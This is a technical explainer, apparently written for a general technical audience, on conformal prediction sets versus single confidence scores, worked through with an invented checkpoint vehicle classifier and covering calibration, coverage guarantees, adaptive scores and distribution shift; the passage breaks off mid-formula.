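# Conformal prediction sets as an alternative to single confidence scores for operators

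## Confidence scores and prediction sets on an operator's screen

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a classifier's output into a list of possible answers. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories, or labels. The designer fixes a rate in advance, such as 90%, and the method makes the lists long enough to include the right label that often. The usual display shows only the most likely label and a confidence score, which the reader takes to be the probability that the label is right.

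For example, a checkpoint camera might use a classifier to sort passing vehicles into truck, bus, tractor, armoured carrier and tank. An operator sees the output and decides whether to stop each vehicle or wave it through. Image A shows a vehicle side-on in good light, and the model gives nearly all of the score to one label. Image B is hazy, and the model gives truck 0.45, armoured carrier 0.35, bus 0.12, tank 0.05 and tractor 0.03. For image B, one kind of screen would show "truck, 45%". Another would show "truck or armoured carrier" with a stated coverage of 90%, which means that over many vehicles about nine lists in ten contain the true label.

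The checkpoint example is invented, but researchers do study confidence scores for this kind of vehicle. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, tests ways of correcting the scores on radar images of ten military targets, including the T-72 tank and the BTR-70 carrier.

### What the 45% is

The five numbers are softmax scores. The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number per label, with no fixed range, and the softmax function turns these into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

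score of label i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

where z_i is the raw number for label i and K is the number of labels. For image B the raw numbers could be 2.71 for truck, 2.46 for armoured carrier, 1.39 for bus, 0.51 for tank and 0 for tractor. Their exponentials are about 15.0, 11.7, 4.0, 1.7 and 1.0, which add up to 33.4, and 15.0 divided by 33.4 is 0.45.

This arithmetic does not depend on how often the model is right. The result has "the mathematical form of a distribution" (*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, 2026), but it need not match the true odds. For the same image, halving all the raw numbers changes the output to "truck, 33%", and doubling them changes it to "truck, 59%". Neither change affects the order of the labels or the share of vehicles that the model names correctly.

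Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols,

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the score. At the checkpoint, the operator could take "truck, 45%" at face value if the label on the screen were right in 45% of all the cases in which the screen showed that figure.

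Researchers commonly measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. An error of 0.09 means that the scores are off by about nine percentage points on average. Most studies measure the error for the top label alone. A low error therefore suggests that the 0.45 on truck is reliable, but it does not show whether the 0.35 on armoured carrier is, and that score may well matter more at a checkpoint.

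### Too high, too low

Training can push a classifier's confidence scores above its accuracy. A classifier learns by reducing a penalty, the negative logarithm of the score it gives the true label. The penalty is 0.69 when that score is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.9 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by moving the scores closer to 1, and a large network can do this for almost every training image. On new images the network is right less often, but the scores stay high. In one run by Guo and colleagues, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those images rose. They did not claim to have proved the cause.

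"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks," published by Guo and colleagues in 2017, became a standard reference for the view that neural networks are overconfident, but it describes the networks of that time. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found neural networks well calibrated on tasks with two labels. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an older five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence score was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy.

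The finding has not held for every later generation of networks. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image models and found that newer designs, notably the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, were both accurate and well calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three more recent networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand categories, and found their confidence scores too low rather than too high. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer.

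Temperature scaling easily corrects much of this as long as the kind of image doesn't change. It divides all the raw numbers by one constant, which the designer fits on labelled images outside the training data. (Halving the raw numbers for image B, as above, is a temperature of 2.) Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's error to 0.016. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a similar gain for two brain-scan classifiers whose scores were also somewhat low. A temperature of about 0.62 reduced their errors from 0.066 and 0.072 to 0.020 and 0.016. However, Hekler and colleagues found that on badly corrupted versions of the ImageNet photographs, EVA's error was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than with no correction. Their ranking of networks also did not hold for four collections of medical images, where the convolutional designs, ResNet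 and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the transformers.

Confidence scores from vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can also be unreliable. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) asked eight of these models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick the picture that matched a description and report their confidence on a 100-point scale. The reported confidence was often higher than the accuracy. The models generate this number as text, but scores that researchers compute from output probabilities, as softmax scores are, can be poorly calibrated too. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that letting models reason step by step before answering worsened the calibration of one such score in most settings, in one case raising the error from 0.047 to 0.200.

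An average can also hide scores that are too low and scores that are too high. One version of the model in *UniJev* (2026) was right 79.2% of the time with an average score of 75.3%, which looks like mild underconfidence. About half of its answers on images had scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and nearly all of those answers were right, so the scores were too low. A few answers on text had scores above 0.95, which were too high because only 70% of those answers were right.

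The closest case to the checkpoint is the network in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), which predicts only whether an image contains a vehicle. Its scores were too close to 0 and 1. But results vary so much with the network, its training and the kind of image that knowing the checkpoint uses a neural network isn't enough to tell whether "truck, 45%" is too high or too low. That requires checking the scores against labelled images from the checkpoint's camera.

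### What the 90% is

Conformal prediction makes that check part of the method. A prediction set is the list of labels the system offers as possible for one case, such as truck and armoured carrier for image B. Image A would probably get a singleton set, which has exactly one label. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. The designer chooses an error rate, α, which *Hedging predictions in machine learning* describes as "the probability of error we are willing to tolerate". The target coverage is 1 − α, so an α of 0.1 gives a target of 90%.

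To reach the target, the designer needs a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training. For each case, the designer computes a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the label fits the image according to the model. The simplest choice is one minus the softmax score. The designer then sets a threshold that about 90% of the true labels in the calibration set meet, and the list for a new image includes every label that meets it. In the simplest version, the cut-off for image B is a softmax score between 0.12 (the bus) and 0.35 (the armoured carrier).

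The 90% comes from counting past cases, not from adding softmax scores, which total only 0.80 for truck and armoured carrier. It does not require calibrated scores. If a network's scores are all too high, they are also too high on the calibration images, and the threshold moves accordingly.

The method does require the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable, as with cards from a well-shuffled deck. This condition fails if the calibration photographs were taken in July and the new vehicles appear in December fog. It also fails if a column of twenty tanks appears on one morning. Statisticians call it distribution shift when the cases met in use differ from those in the calibration set.

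Even when the condition holds, the 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all cases. Suppose that armoured carriers make up 5% of the traffic. The sets could miss every one of them and still contain the true label for 95% of vehicles. Conditional coverage would hold for each individual image or, in a weaker form, for each group that the designer names, such as images taken at night. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the individual form cannot be achieved without assumptions about how the data arise, yet some applied papers describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. The 90% shown next to image B is the share of sets expected to contain the true label over many vehicles, not the chance that this vehicle is a truck or an armoured carrier.

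The method is older than the networks it is now applied to. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik introduced the first version in *Learning by Transduction* (1998). A 2002 variant sets the calibration cases aside once, so the designer does not have to retrain the model for every new case, which makes the method practical for large networks. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer published a book on the theory, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, in 2005. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2021 tutorial by Anastasios Angelopoulos and Stephen Bates, credits Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues with popularizing the method in the United States.

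### The case for each display

Advocates of prediction sets point out that people who are unsure of an answer say so and name alternatives. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) argues that a conformal set does both. The set lists the alternatives, and a longer list indicates more doubt. Image A gets one label, image B gets two, and a shape in thick fog might get four. A top-k display also offers alternatives, but it always lists the model's k highest-scored labels, so the length of the list doesn't show whether an image is easy or hard.

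Hullman and colleagues are more sceptical of sets, but they note that sets can draw attention to possibilities a person might overlook. Their example is a doctor who assesses skin conditions from patients' photographs. When the doctor has little time per case, the conditions that come to mind may depend on which cases came in recently, and a short list can correct for that. An operator who has seen only trucks all week faces a similar problem. The set for image B includes "armoured carrier", a possibility that "truck, 45%" leaves out.

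The argument for scores is that they rank the options and can be weighed against how bad each mistake would be. If a calibrated model gives a moderate probability to a rare but deadly skin disease, the doctor can send the patient straight to a specialist even though something harmless is more likely. At the checkpoint, suppose that letting an armoured carrier through is ten times as bad as stopping a vehicle for nothing. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the probability of a carrier is above one in eleven, or about 9%, and 35% is far above that. The set shows both labels without probabilities, so the operator can't tell which is more likely but must still choose one action. Cresswell and colleagues themselves call this the main drawback of prediction sets.

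However, this argument supports the first screen less than it seems to, because that screen does not show the 35%. It shows only "truck, 45%", so the operator cannot see the other four labels or how the remaining 55% is divided among them. To let the operator weigh the consequences of each possible error, a display would also have to show the score for armoured carrier. That score would have to be calibrated, and checking the top label does not establish that it is. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed to calibrate scores across all labels grow exponentially with the number of labels. Calibration may be manageable for five vehicles, but it would be much harder for a catalogue of two hundred.

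The choice between a confidence score and a prediction set depends on several questions that can't be answered from the displays alone. Do the sets still contain the true label 90% of the time when the season, camera or traffic changes, and if not, can the system correct them as outcomes come in? How long do the sets get? A set that lists all five vehicles always contains the true one but doesn't help the operator. Do people decide better with sets than with a calibrated score, a top-k list or no help at all? These are separate comparisons, and Cresswell and colleagues, for instance, tested sets only against fixed-length lists and no help. Should the operator be free to choose a label outside the set? Do experts benefit as well as novices, and do sets help with armoured carriers as well as trucks? Do results from volunteers who label photographs on a website carry over to real sensors, and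 to people who have to answer for the decision?

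## How a conformal set is built and what its guarantee covers

The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction (2002), sets the calibration cases aside once. The classifier stays fixed after training, and calibration only adds a threshold.

Suppose the checkpoint's engineer has set aside 19 labelled photographs (n = 19) and wants 90% coverage (α = 0.1). Nineteen is too few for real use, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The procedure has four steps.

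1. Run the classifier on each of the 19 photographs and note the softmax score it gives the true label.
2. Subtract that number from 1 to get the photograph's nonconformity score. If the classifier gives a truck 0.92 for "truck", the score is 0.08. If it gives an armoured carrier only 0.15 for "armoured carrier", the score is 0.85.
3. Sort the 19 nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Here 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score.
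4. For a new photograph, compute 1 minus the softmax score for every possible label, and list each label for which the result is at or below the threshold.

Say the sorted scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, 0.66, 0.74, 0.85 and 0.93. The 18th is 0.85, so a label needs a softmax score of at least 0.15 to be on the list. For image B, the hazy one, the calculation looks like this:

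| Label | Softmax score | Nonconformity score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.45 | 0.55 | 5 | 0.30 | yes |
| Armoured carrier | 0.35 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.25 | yes |
| Bus | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.10 | no |
| Tank | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | no |
| Tractor | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.05 | no |

The same set can be built from p-values, as Vovk (2012) does in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. For each label, the designer counts the calibration scores at least as high as that label's score, adds 1 and divides by n + 1. The set contains every label with a p-value above α. A p-value measures how unusual the image would be if the label were right. It is not the probability that the label is right, and the five p-values in the table add up to 0.75 rather than 1. The same p-values give the set for any error rate. At an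 α of 0.05, for example, the set would include the bus as well as the truck and the carrier. Vovk advises designers to look at several error rates in practice rather than fix on one.

### Why the rate comes out at 90%

The proof is short. Take the nonconformity score of the new photograph's true label and put it with the 19 calibration scores. If the 20 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places from smallest to largest. The set misses the true label only when the new score is above the 18th smallest calibration score, which means that it is in 19th or 20th place. Two places out of 20 is 10%. In general, when no two scores are equal,

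P(s_new ≤ s_(k)) = k / (n + 1), with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where s_(k) is the k-th smallest calibration score. Because of the rounding up, this is never less than 1 − α. The engineer doesn't know the new vehicle's true label, but the argument doesn't need it. The set contains every label that meets the threshold, so it contains the true one whenever the true one meets it.

The n + 1 in the formula matters most for small calibration sets. With ten cases, an engineer might take the ninth smallest score and expect 90% coverage, but the new case's score can rank in any of eleven places, and nine out of eleven is only 82%. The formula selects the tenth score, which gives 91% coverage. With fewer than nine cases, no calibration score is high enough for a 90% target, so the set must include every label. Rounding up can push coverage above the target, but by at most 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties.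 With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is therefore between 90% and 90.1%.

The proof doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes the method as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. The engineer must still keep the calibration photographs out of training. A classifier usually gives higher confidence scores to the true labels of images it has trained on, so the calibration scores would be too low, the threshold too strict and the coverage below 90%. The 20 cases would no longer be exchangeable, which also happens when conditions at the checkpoint change.

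A bad classifier makes the sets longer but doesn't reduce their coverage. If the softmax scores were random numbers, the threshold would admit each label, right or wrong, 90% of the time, and the sets would average 4.5 of the five vehicles. Such a system would pass any coverage test, so an engineer also has to check the length of the sets to know whether they are useful.

### One calibration set, one threshold

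The rank argument averages over the random choice of both the next vehicle and the calibration photographs. But the engineer usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months. With a different 19 photographs, the 18th score might have been 0.89 rather than 0.85, and image B's list would have included the bus.

Vovk worked out how much the true coverage varies from one calibration set to the next. If the cases are independent and no scores are tied, the coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of bell-like curves between 0 and 1:

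coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), with l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For n = 19 and α = 0.1 this is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The engineer has roughly an 8% chance of a threshold with true coverage below 80%, and a 25% chance of one above 95%. The standard deviation drops to about 3 points with 100 cases and 0.9 points with 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends about 1,000 for most purposes, since coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%.

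A designer who wants more than an average can lower the error rate to leave a margin. Vovk proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true error rate is no higher than

α + √(−ln δ / 2n)

With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1, the margin is 3.4 points. An engineer who calibrates for an error rate of 6.6% instead of 10% can therefore be 90% sure that coverage is at least 90%, but the lists will be longer. The exact Beta distribution gives a smaller margin than this conservative formula. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes research on this kind of guarantee as increasingly popular.

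Chance also affects any trial of the finished system. Suppose the engineer sets a 90% target, calibrates on 1,000 images and checks the sets on 100 more. The share of sets that contain the true label has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, nearly all of it due to the small size of the trial, so a result of 85% would not be strong evidence that something is wrong.

The classifier can't learn from photographs in the calibration set. When labelled images are scarce, a designer can instead use cross-validation, which trains several classifiers and leaves out a different part of the data each time. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, applied this to classification and often got smaller sets. Cross-validation takes longer to compute, and its proven guarantee is weaker. For a target of 90%, it guarantees 80% coverage, or slightly less in some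 versions. In the paper's experiments, coverage was still usually at or above 90%.

### Scores that adapt to hard images

Scoring labels by one minus the softmax score tends to give the smallest sets on average, but it applies the same cut-off to every image. The true label almost always passes on easy images, where one label has nearly all of the softmax score, but its score can easily fall below the cut-off on hard images, where the scores are spread over many labels. The sets therefore contain the true label more than 90% of the time for easy images and less than 90% of the time for hard ones.

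Romano and colleagues designed a score to even this out, and later papers call it adaptive prediction sets, or APS. They started from the ideal case in which softmax scores are true probabilities. The best set would then include the most likely label, then the next, and so on until the total reached 90%. For image B, the running totals are 0.45 for truck, 0.80 with the carrier and 0.92 with the bus, so the set would have three labels. Real softmax scores are not true probabilities, so APS uses the running total as the nonconformity score and calibrates it in the usual way. If lists with a total of up to 0.93 contain the true label for 90% of the calibration cases, the threshold is 0.93. Image B again gets truck, carrier and bus, one label more than with the simple score.

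The full version of the score includes a random number:

s(x, y) = (total softmax score of the labels ranked above y) + u × (softmax score of y)

where u is drawn evenly between 0 and 1 for each image. The random part corrects for an odd effect of running totals. Suppose that image A, the clear one, is a truck and the classifier gives truck 0.97. Without u, the true label's nonconformity score would be 0.97, as if the image were a very hard one. With u, it lies anywhere between 0 and 0.97. If the softmax scores were true probabilities, the true label's score would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every image, easy or hard, and a single threshold would miss the same share of both.

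How well this works depends on the classifier. Romano and colleagues tested the methods on images of handwritten digits by searching for the slice with the worst coverage among those containing at least a tenth of the data. With a neural network, APS maintained 90% coverage even in that slice, but the single softmax cut-off did not. With a random forest, which estimated the probabilities poorly, all the methods fell short of 90%.

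APS also produces very long lists when there are many labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, traced this to the lowest-ranked labels. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, a network gives hundreds of labels tiny scores, and their order is mostly noise. When the true label is among them, APS adds up the scores of many wrong labels before reaching it. If that happens often enough in the calibration set, the threshold rises and the lists get longer for every image.

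Their solution is regularized adaptive prediction sets, or RAPS, which adds a penalty to the score of labels far down the list:

s_RAPS(x, y) = s(x, y) + λ × max(0, rank of y − k_reg)

The designer chooses the size of the penalty, λ, and the rank after which it applies, k_reg. With λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2, the third label's score goes up by 0.1 and the fourth's by 0.2. The calibration step is the same, so the 90% guarantee still holds. With a heavy enough penalty, a RAPS set is never longer than the shortest top-k list that reaches the same coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the methods on nine networks, and coverage was 90% in every row below.

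| Network | Top label right | Average length, APS | Average length, RAPS | Average length, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 19.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 16.2 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 89.1 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

ResNet-18 and Inception are about equally accurate, but Inception's APS lists are more than five times as long, which suggests that noise among unlikely labels matters more than accuracy for APS. The length of RAPS lists follows accuracy more closely. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of similar photographs, ResNeXt-101 was right only 67.8% of the time. After recalibration on these photographs, RAPS kept its coverage at 90%, but its lists grew from 2.0 labels to 6.2. The checkpoint has only five vehicles and so no long tail of unlikely labels, which means RAPS would matter much less there than for a catalogue of hundreds.

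Shortening the lists makes them less likely to contain the true label for hard images. Angelopoulos and colleagues grouped one network's sets by length and measured each group's coverage. Without a penalty, sets of at most one label contained the true one 88% of the time, and sets of more than 100 labels did so 97% of the time. With the heaviest penalty, coverage was 94% for sets of two or three labels and 83% for sets of four to six. A longer list is therefore less reliable under a heavy penalty, although an operator may well read it as more cautious. With a light penalty, coverage varied less across the groups, between 86% and 92%.

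### Empty sets

Conformal sets can be empty. With the simple score, this happens when no label reaches the cut-off. Suppose the checkpoint gets a better classifier that is right 97% of the time and usually very confident. Its calibration scores would be low, and the 18th smallest might be 0.30. A label would then need a softmax score of at least 0.70, and image B has none that high. Listing only the top label for every vehicle would give 97% coverage, so a threshold set for 90% coverage has to leave some sets empty.

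Vovk's experiment with a public collection of 4,601 messages shows that a different random split of the data can change whether some prediction sets are empty or some contain both labels. The task was to tell spam from ordinary email at an error rate of 5%, about the same as the classifier's own. Of eight runs with different splits, three produced some sets with both labels and no empty ones, and the other five produced some empty sets and none with both labels. The highest share in any run was 2.7% for each kind.

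APS can produce an empty set even when the classifier is nearly certain, because of the random number u. With a threshold of 0.90, APS leaves out image A's "truck" at 0.97 whenever u is above 0.93, which happens about 7% of the time. This is deliberate, because a label with a 97% chance of being right must sometimes be left out for the coverage for that image to be exactly 90%.

An empty set is hard for an operator to interpret, because the image may be unusual or the engineer may have set the coverage target below the classifier's accuracy. The simplest fix is to show the top label whenever the set would be empty, which cannot lower coverage. The tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates includes a rule of this kind in its version of APS. The engineer can also choose a lower error rate, so that the method discards fewer correct labels.

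### What the average leaves out

The 90% is an average over many vehicles, so it does not apply to every individual set. For example, an empty set is always wrong, while a set with all five vehicles is always right. For any other set an operator sees, conformal prediction does not give the probability that the set is right.

Suppose 80% of the checkpoint's images are clear and 20% are hazy. Sets that contain the true label for 95% of the clear images and 70% of the hazy ones have 90% coverage overall (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90). Vovk found a similar gap in the email experiment. The error rate averaged 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for messages with many, though the target was 5% for all messages.

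Conditional coverage for each individual image would rule such gaps out:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x

where C(X) is the prediction set for image X. Vovk proved what this guarantee costs a method that makes no assumptions about how images and labels are related: it has to list every label, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 1 − α. This holds for almost every image that has no real chance of turning up twice, and photographs practically never repeat pixel for pixel. The lists would average at least 4.5 of the five vehicles, even for images as clear as A. That is no better than the sets from a classifier with random scores.

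The reason is that no amount of data can rule out a rare exception. Suppose a method leaves "tank" off the list for images like A more than 10% of the time. Take a group of images around A so narrow that the engineer's labelled data almost certainly contain none of them. Suppose also that a second checkpoint is identical except that every vehicle in this group is a tank. The engineer's data would look the same at both checkpoints, so the method would omit "tank" equally often. At the second checkpoint, each omission is a miss, so coverage for these images falls below 90%. Since the engineer can't tell the checkpoints apart, the guarantee has to hold at both, and the method has to list "tank" at least 90% of the time. The same argument works for every other label.

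The bound can't be improved, as a useless method demonstrates. If a program ignores the image and displays all five labels 90% of the time and a blank screen otherwise, it has exactly 90% coverage for every image.

A weaker guarantee might seem good enough, since a checkpoint could tolerate poor coverage for a handful of odd images as long as no sizeable group does badly. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied methods that guarantee coverage of 1 − α in every possible group that makes up at least a share δ of the cases. A simple way to get this is to run the ordinary method at an error rate of α × δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the error rate is 0.5%, or about five misses in 1,000 vehicles. A group with a 5% share has 50 members, so even if all five misses were in that group, its coverage would still be 90%.

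However, the sets now have to contain the true label 99.5% of the time, so they are much longer. The engineer also needs at least 199 calibration cases before any of the scores can serve as the threshold. Barber and colleagues proved that no other method does essentially better. For any method with this guarantee,

average length ≥ the minimum, over c from 0 to 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

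where L is the shortest average length that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve at that coverage. Setting c = 1 gives the simple method above, and smaller values allow for methods that sometimes return an empty set. The theorem is about numerical outcomes, such as a fall in blood pressure, and "length" is the width of a range of numbers. It does not directly cover lists of labels, but Vovk's theorem does.

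The guarantee is hard to achieve because it must hold for every group, including groups that nobody would think of naming. Barber and colleagues showed that it becomes achievable for a limited family of groups. Their result depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If the groups can divide almost any 2n + 2 points in every possible way, the bound above still applies (for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee). If the VC dimension is small compared with δn/log²(n), a modified conformal method can come close to the shortest possible ranges when the data are well-behaved.

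Even a natural family of groups can be too rich. Groups of the form "all images within some distance of this one" have a VC dimension of d + 1, where d is the number of values that describe an image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if the engineer measured distance on the raw pixels, the negative result would apply to any calibration set of up to about 75,000 cases. A short list of groups fixed in advance, such as day and night, avoids this problem.

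Angelopoulos and colleagues question whether full conditional coverage is the right aim for images. A clear photograph usually has only one possible label, so a perfect classifier could get exactly 90% coverage for each photograph only by showing the right label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. They suggest aiming instead for 90% coverage at every set length, so that a set of four labels is as reliable as a set of one. When they chose the RAPS penalty with this aim, the largest gap from 90% in any length group was 4.8 points for the ResNeXt-101, down from 8.8 with APS. This aim suits operators better because they can see how long a set is. It does not help with groups such as hazy images, in which short and long sets may both be less reliable than usual.

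### Separate thresholds and what they cost

If the designer can name the groups, the remedy is to calibrate each one separately. The engineer sorts the calibration photographs into day and night, computes a threshold for each group, and uses the one that matches the new image. The rank argument then applies within each group, so each has at least 90% coverage. These are called Mondrian methods, after the title of a 2003 report by Vovk and colleagues.

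The engineer can also calibrate by label, setting a separate threshold for each label from calibration cases of that kind. Because a new vehicle's label is unknown, each candidate label is compared with its own threshold. Suppose the classifier often fails to recognize armoured carriers, and their threshold is 0.92, while the trucks' is 0.60. "Armoured carrier" then needs a softmax score of only 0.08 to be on the list, and "truck" needs 0.40. The sets will contain the true label for at least 90% of carriers, however rare carriers are, but "armoured carrier" will also appear on the lists of many trucks. Even the most likely label can be left out. If the trucks' threshold were 0.50, image B's list would include "armoured carrier" but not "truck", although "truck" has the higher softmax score.

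In Vovk's email experiment, separate thresholds removed most of the difference between the labels. With one threshold, the error rate averaged 3.6% for email and 9.1% for spam. With a threshold for each label, it was 5.1% and 5.2%. Sets with both labels became more common, but only from 0.4% to 1.2% of messages. The designer can also choose a different error rate for each label. Vovk's example is that losing a real email does more harm than letting some spam through. The checkpoint's engineer might accept an error rate of 10% for trucks and only 1% for carriers. (Whether equal coverage leads to equally good decisions by operators is a separate question.)

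Each category needs its own calibration set, which increases the amount of data required. A threshold can't be set without at least nine cases per category for a 90% target, or 99 for a 99% target, and with so few cases the true coverage can be far from the target. Vovk suggests avoiding categories of fewer than about 100 cases, which corresponds to a standard deviation in coverage of 3 points at a 90% target. The labels that most need their own threshold usually have the fewest examples. If carriers are 5% of the traffic, the engineer has to label about 2,000 passing vehicles to get 100 carriers, and about 20,000 to get the 1,000 that the tutorial recommends. If one carrier in five comes at night, getting 100 night-time carriers requires labeling about 10,000 vehicles.

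Groups can overlap, which makes the shortage worse. An image may be taken at night, in rain and by an old camera, and a separate threshold for each combination soon runs out of cases. Barber and colleagues' method uses the highest threshold among the groups that an image belongs to, which is valid but can make lists longer than necessary. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, take a different route, through a weighted form of coverage:

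E[h(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

Here 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise, and h is a weight that the designer attaches to each image. If h is 1 for every image, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. If h is 1 at night and 0 by day, it is 90% coverage at night. Requiring the condition for every possible h would amount to full conditional coverage, to which the impossibility result applies, so the designer chooses a limited collection of weights. These weights can describe overlapping groups or vary smoothly, for example with the amount of haze. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* treats the weighted condition as a partial way around the impossibility result, alongside thresholds by group and by label. A richer collection of weights requires more calibration cases to satisfy the condition without very long lists.

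*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) proposes limiting how uneven the coverage can be, so the designer doesn't have to fix a rate for each group. The method allows the error rate to vary from image to image but limits a kind of average that gives extra weight to high rates. For k = 2, this is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared error rate. If the error rate is 10% for all images, the root mean square is also 10%. In the earlier example, with error rates of 5% for clear images and 30% for hazy ones, the ordinary average is still 10%, but the root mean square is about 14%. To bring it down to 10%, the designer would have to lengthen the lists, and lengthening them for hazy images would reduce it fastest.

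## What happens to coverage when conditions change

The 90% guarantee depends on the new vehicle's nonconformity score being equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. If new images are darker or foggier than the calibration photographs, their true labels will tend to get higher nonconformity scores, and the sets will miss the true label more than 10% of the time.

Coverage can fall even if no single image becomes harder. Suppose that 10% of the calibration photographs show vehicles at night, and that the sets contain the true label for 94% of vehicles by day and 54% by night. The average is on target:

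0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90

Traffic then moves to the hours of darkness, and nights make up 60% of cases:

0.4 × 0.94 + 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.70

The model and the threshold have not changed, and the screen still shows 90% coverage. Separate thresholds for day and night would have prevented this loss of coverage, because 90% coverage in each group gives 90% under any mix of the two. They would not help with a dust storm if the calibration set contained no dust storms.

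### Kinds of change at a checkpoint

Statisticians call the day and night example covariate shift. The inputs change, but the probability of each label for a given image stays the same. A military operator should expect it routinely, because weather, seasons, new cameras and every move to different terrain cause it.

In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but each kind of vehicle looks the same as before. Suppose the sets contain the true label for 50% of armoured carriers and about 92% of other vehicles. Coverage is 90% when carriers are 5% of the traffic, but drops to 75% if an offensive raises their share to 40%. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that practitioners easily overlook this problem. When they resampled a set of tissue images to change only the label frequencies, coverage no longer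 met the target. Operators are likely to meet label shift when the stakes rise, because the mix of vehicles before an attack differs from the mix in a quiet month.

The relation between image and label can also change. If the enemy starts hiding carriers under truck canopies, the kind of image that used to show a truck almost every time will often show a carrier, and the old calibration photographs contain no information about this disguise. A new type of vehicle is worse, because a prediction set can't contain a label the system doesn't have.

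Dependence over time makes misses cluster, even when the long-run mix of conditions is stable. Twenty tanks in a column share the same light, dust and paint, so if the set for one tank misses the true label, the sets for the other nineteen probably do too. Coverage can therefore average 90% over a year and still fall to almost zero on a particular morning.

Finally, an adversary can alter inputs on purpose. Research usually considers small changes to the pixels, which require access to the camera feed or the stored file. At a checkpoint, nets, paint and decoys are more likely threats, and they change the image much more.

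### A bound on the loss

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on how much coverage can fall, whatever the kind of change:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i × d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)), with w̃_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1)

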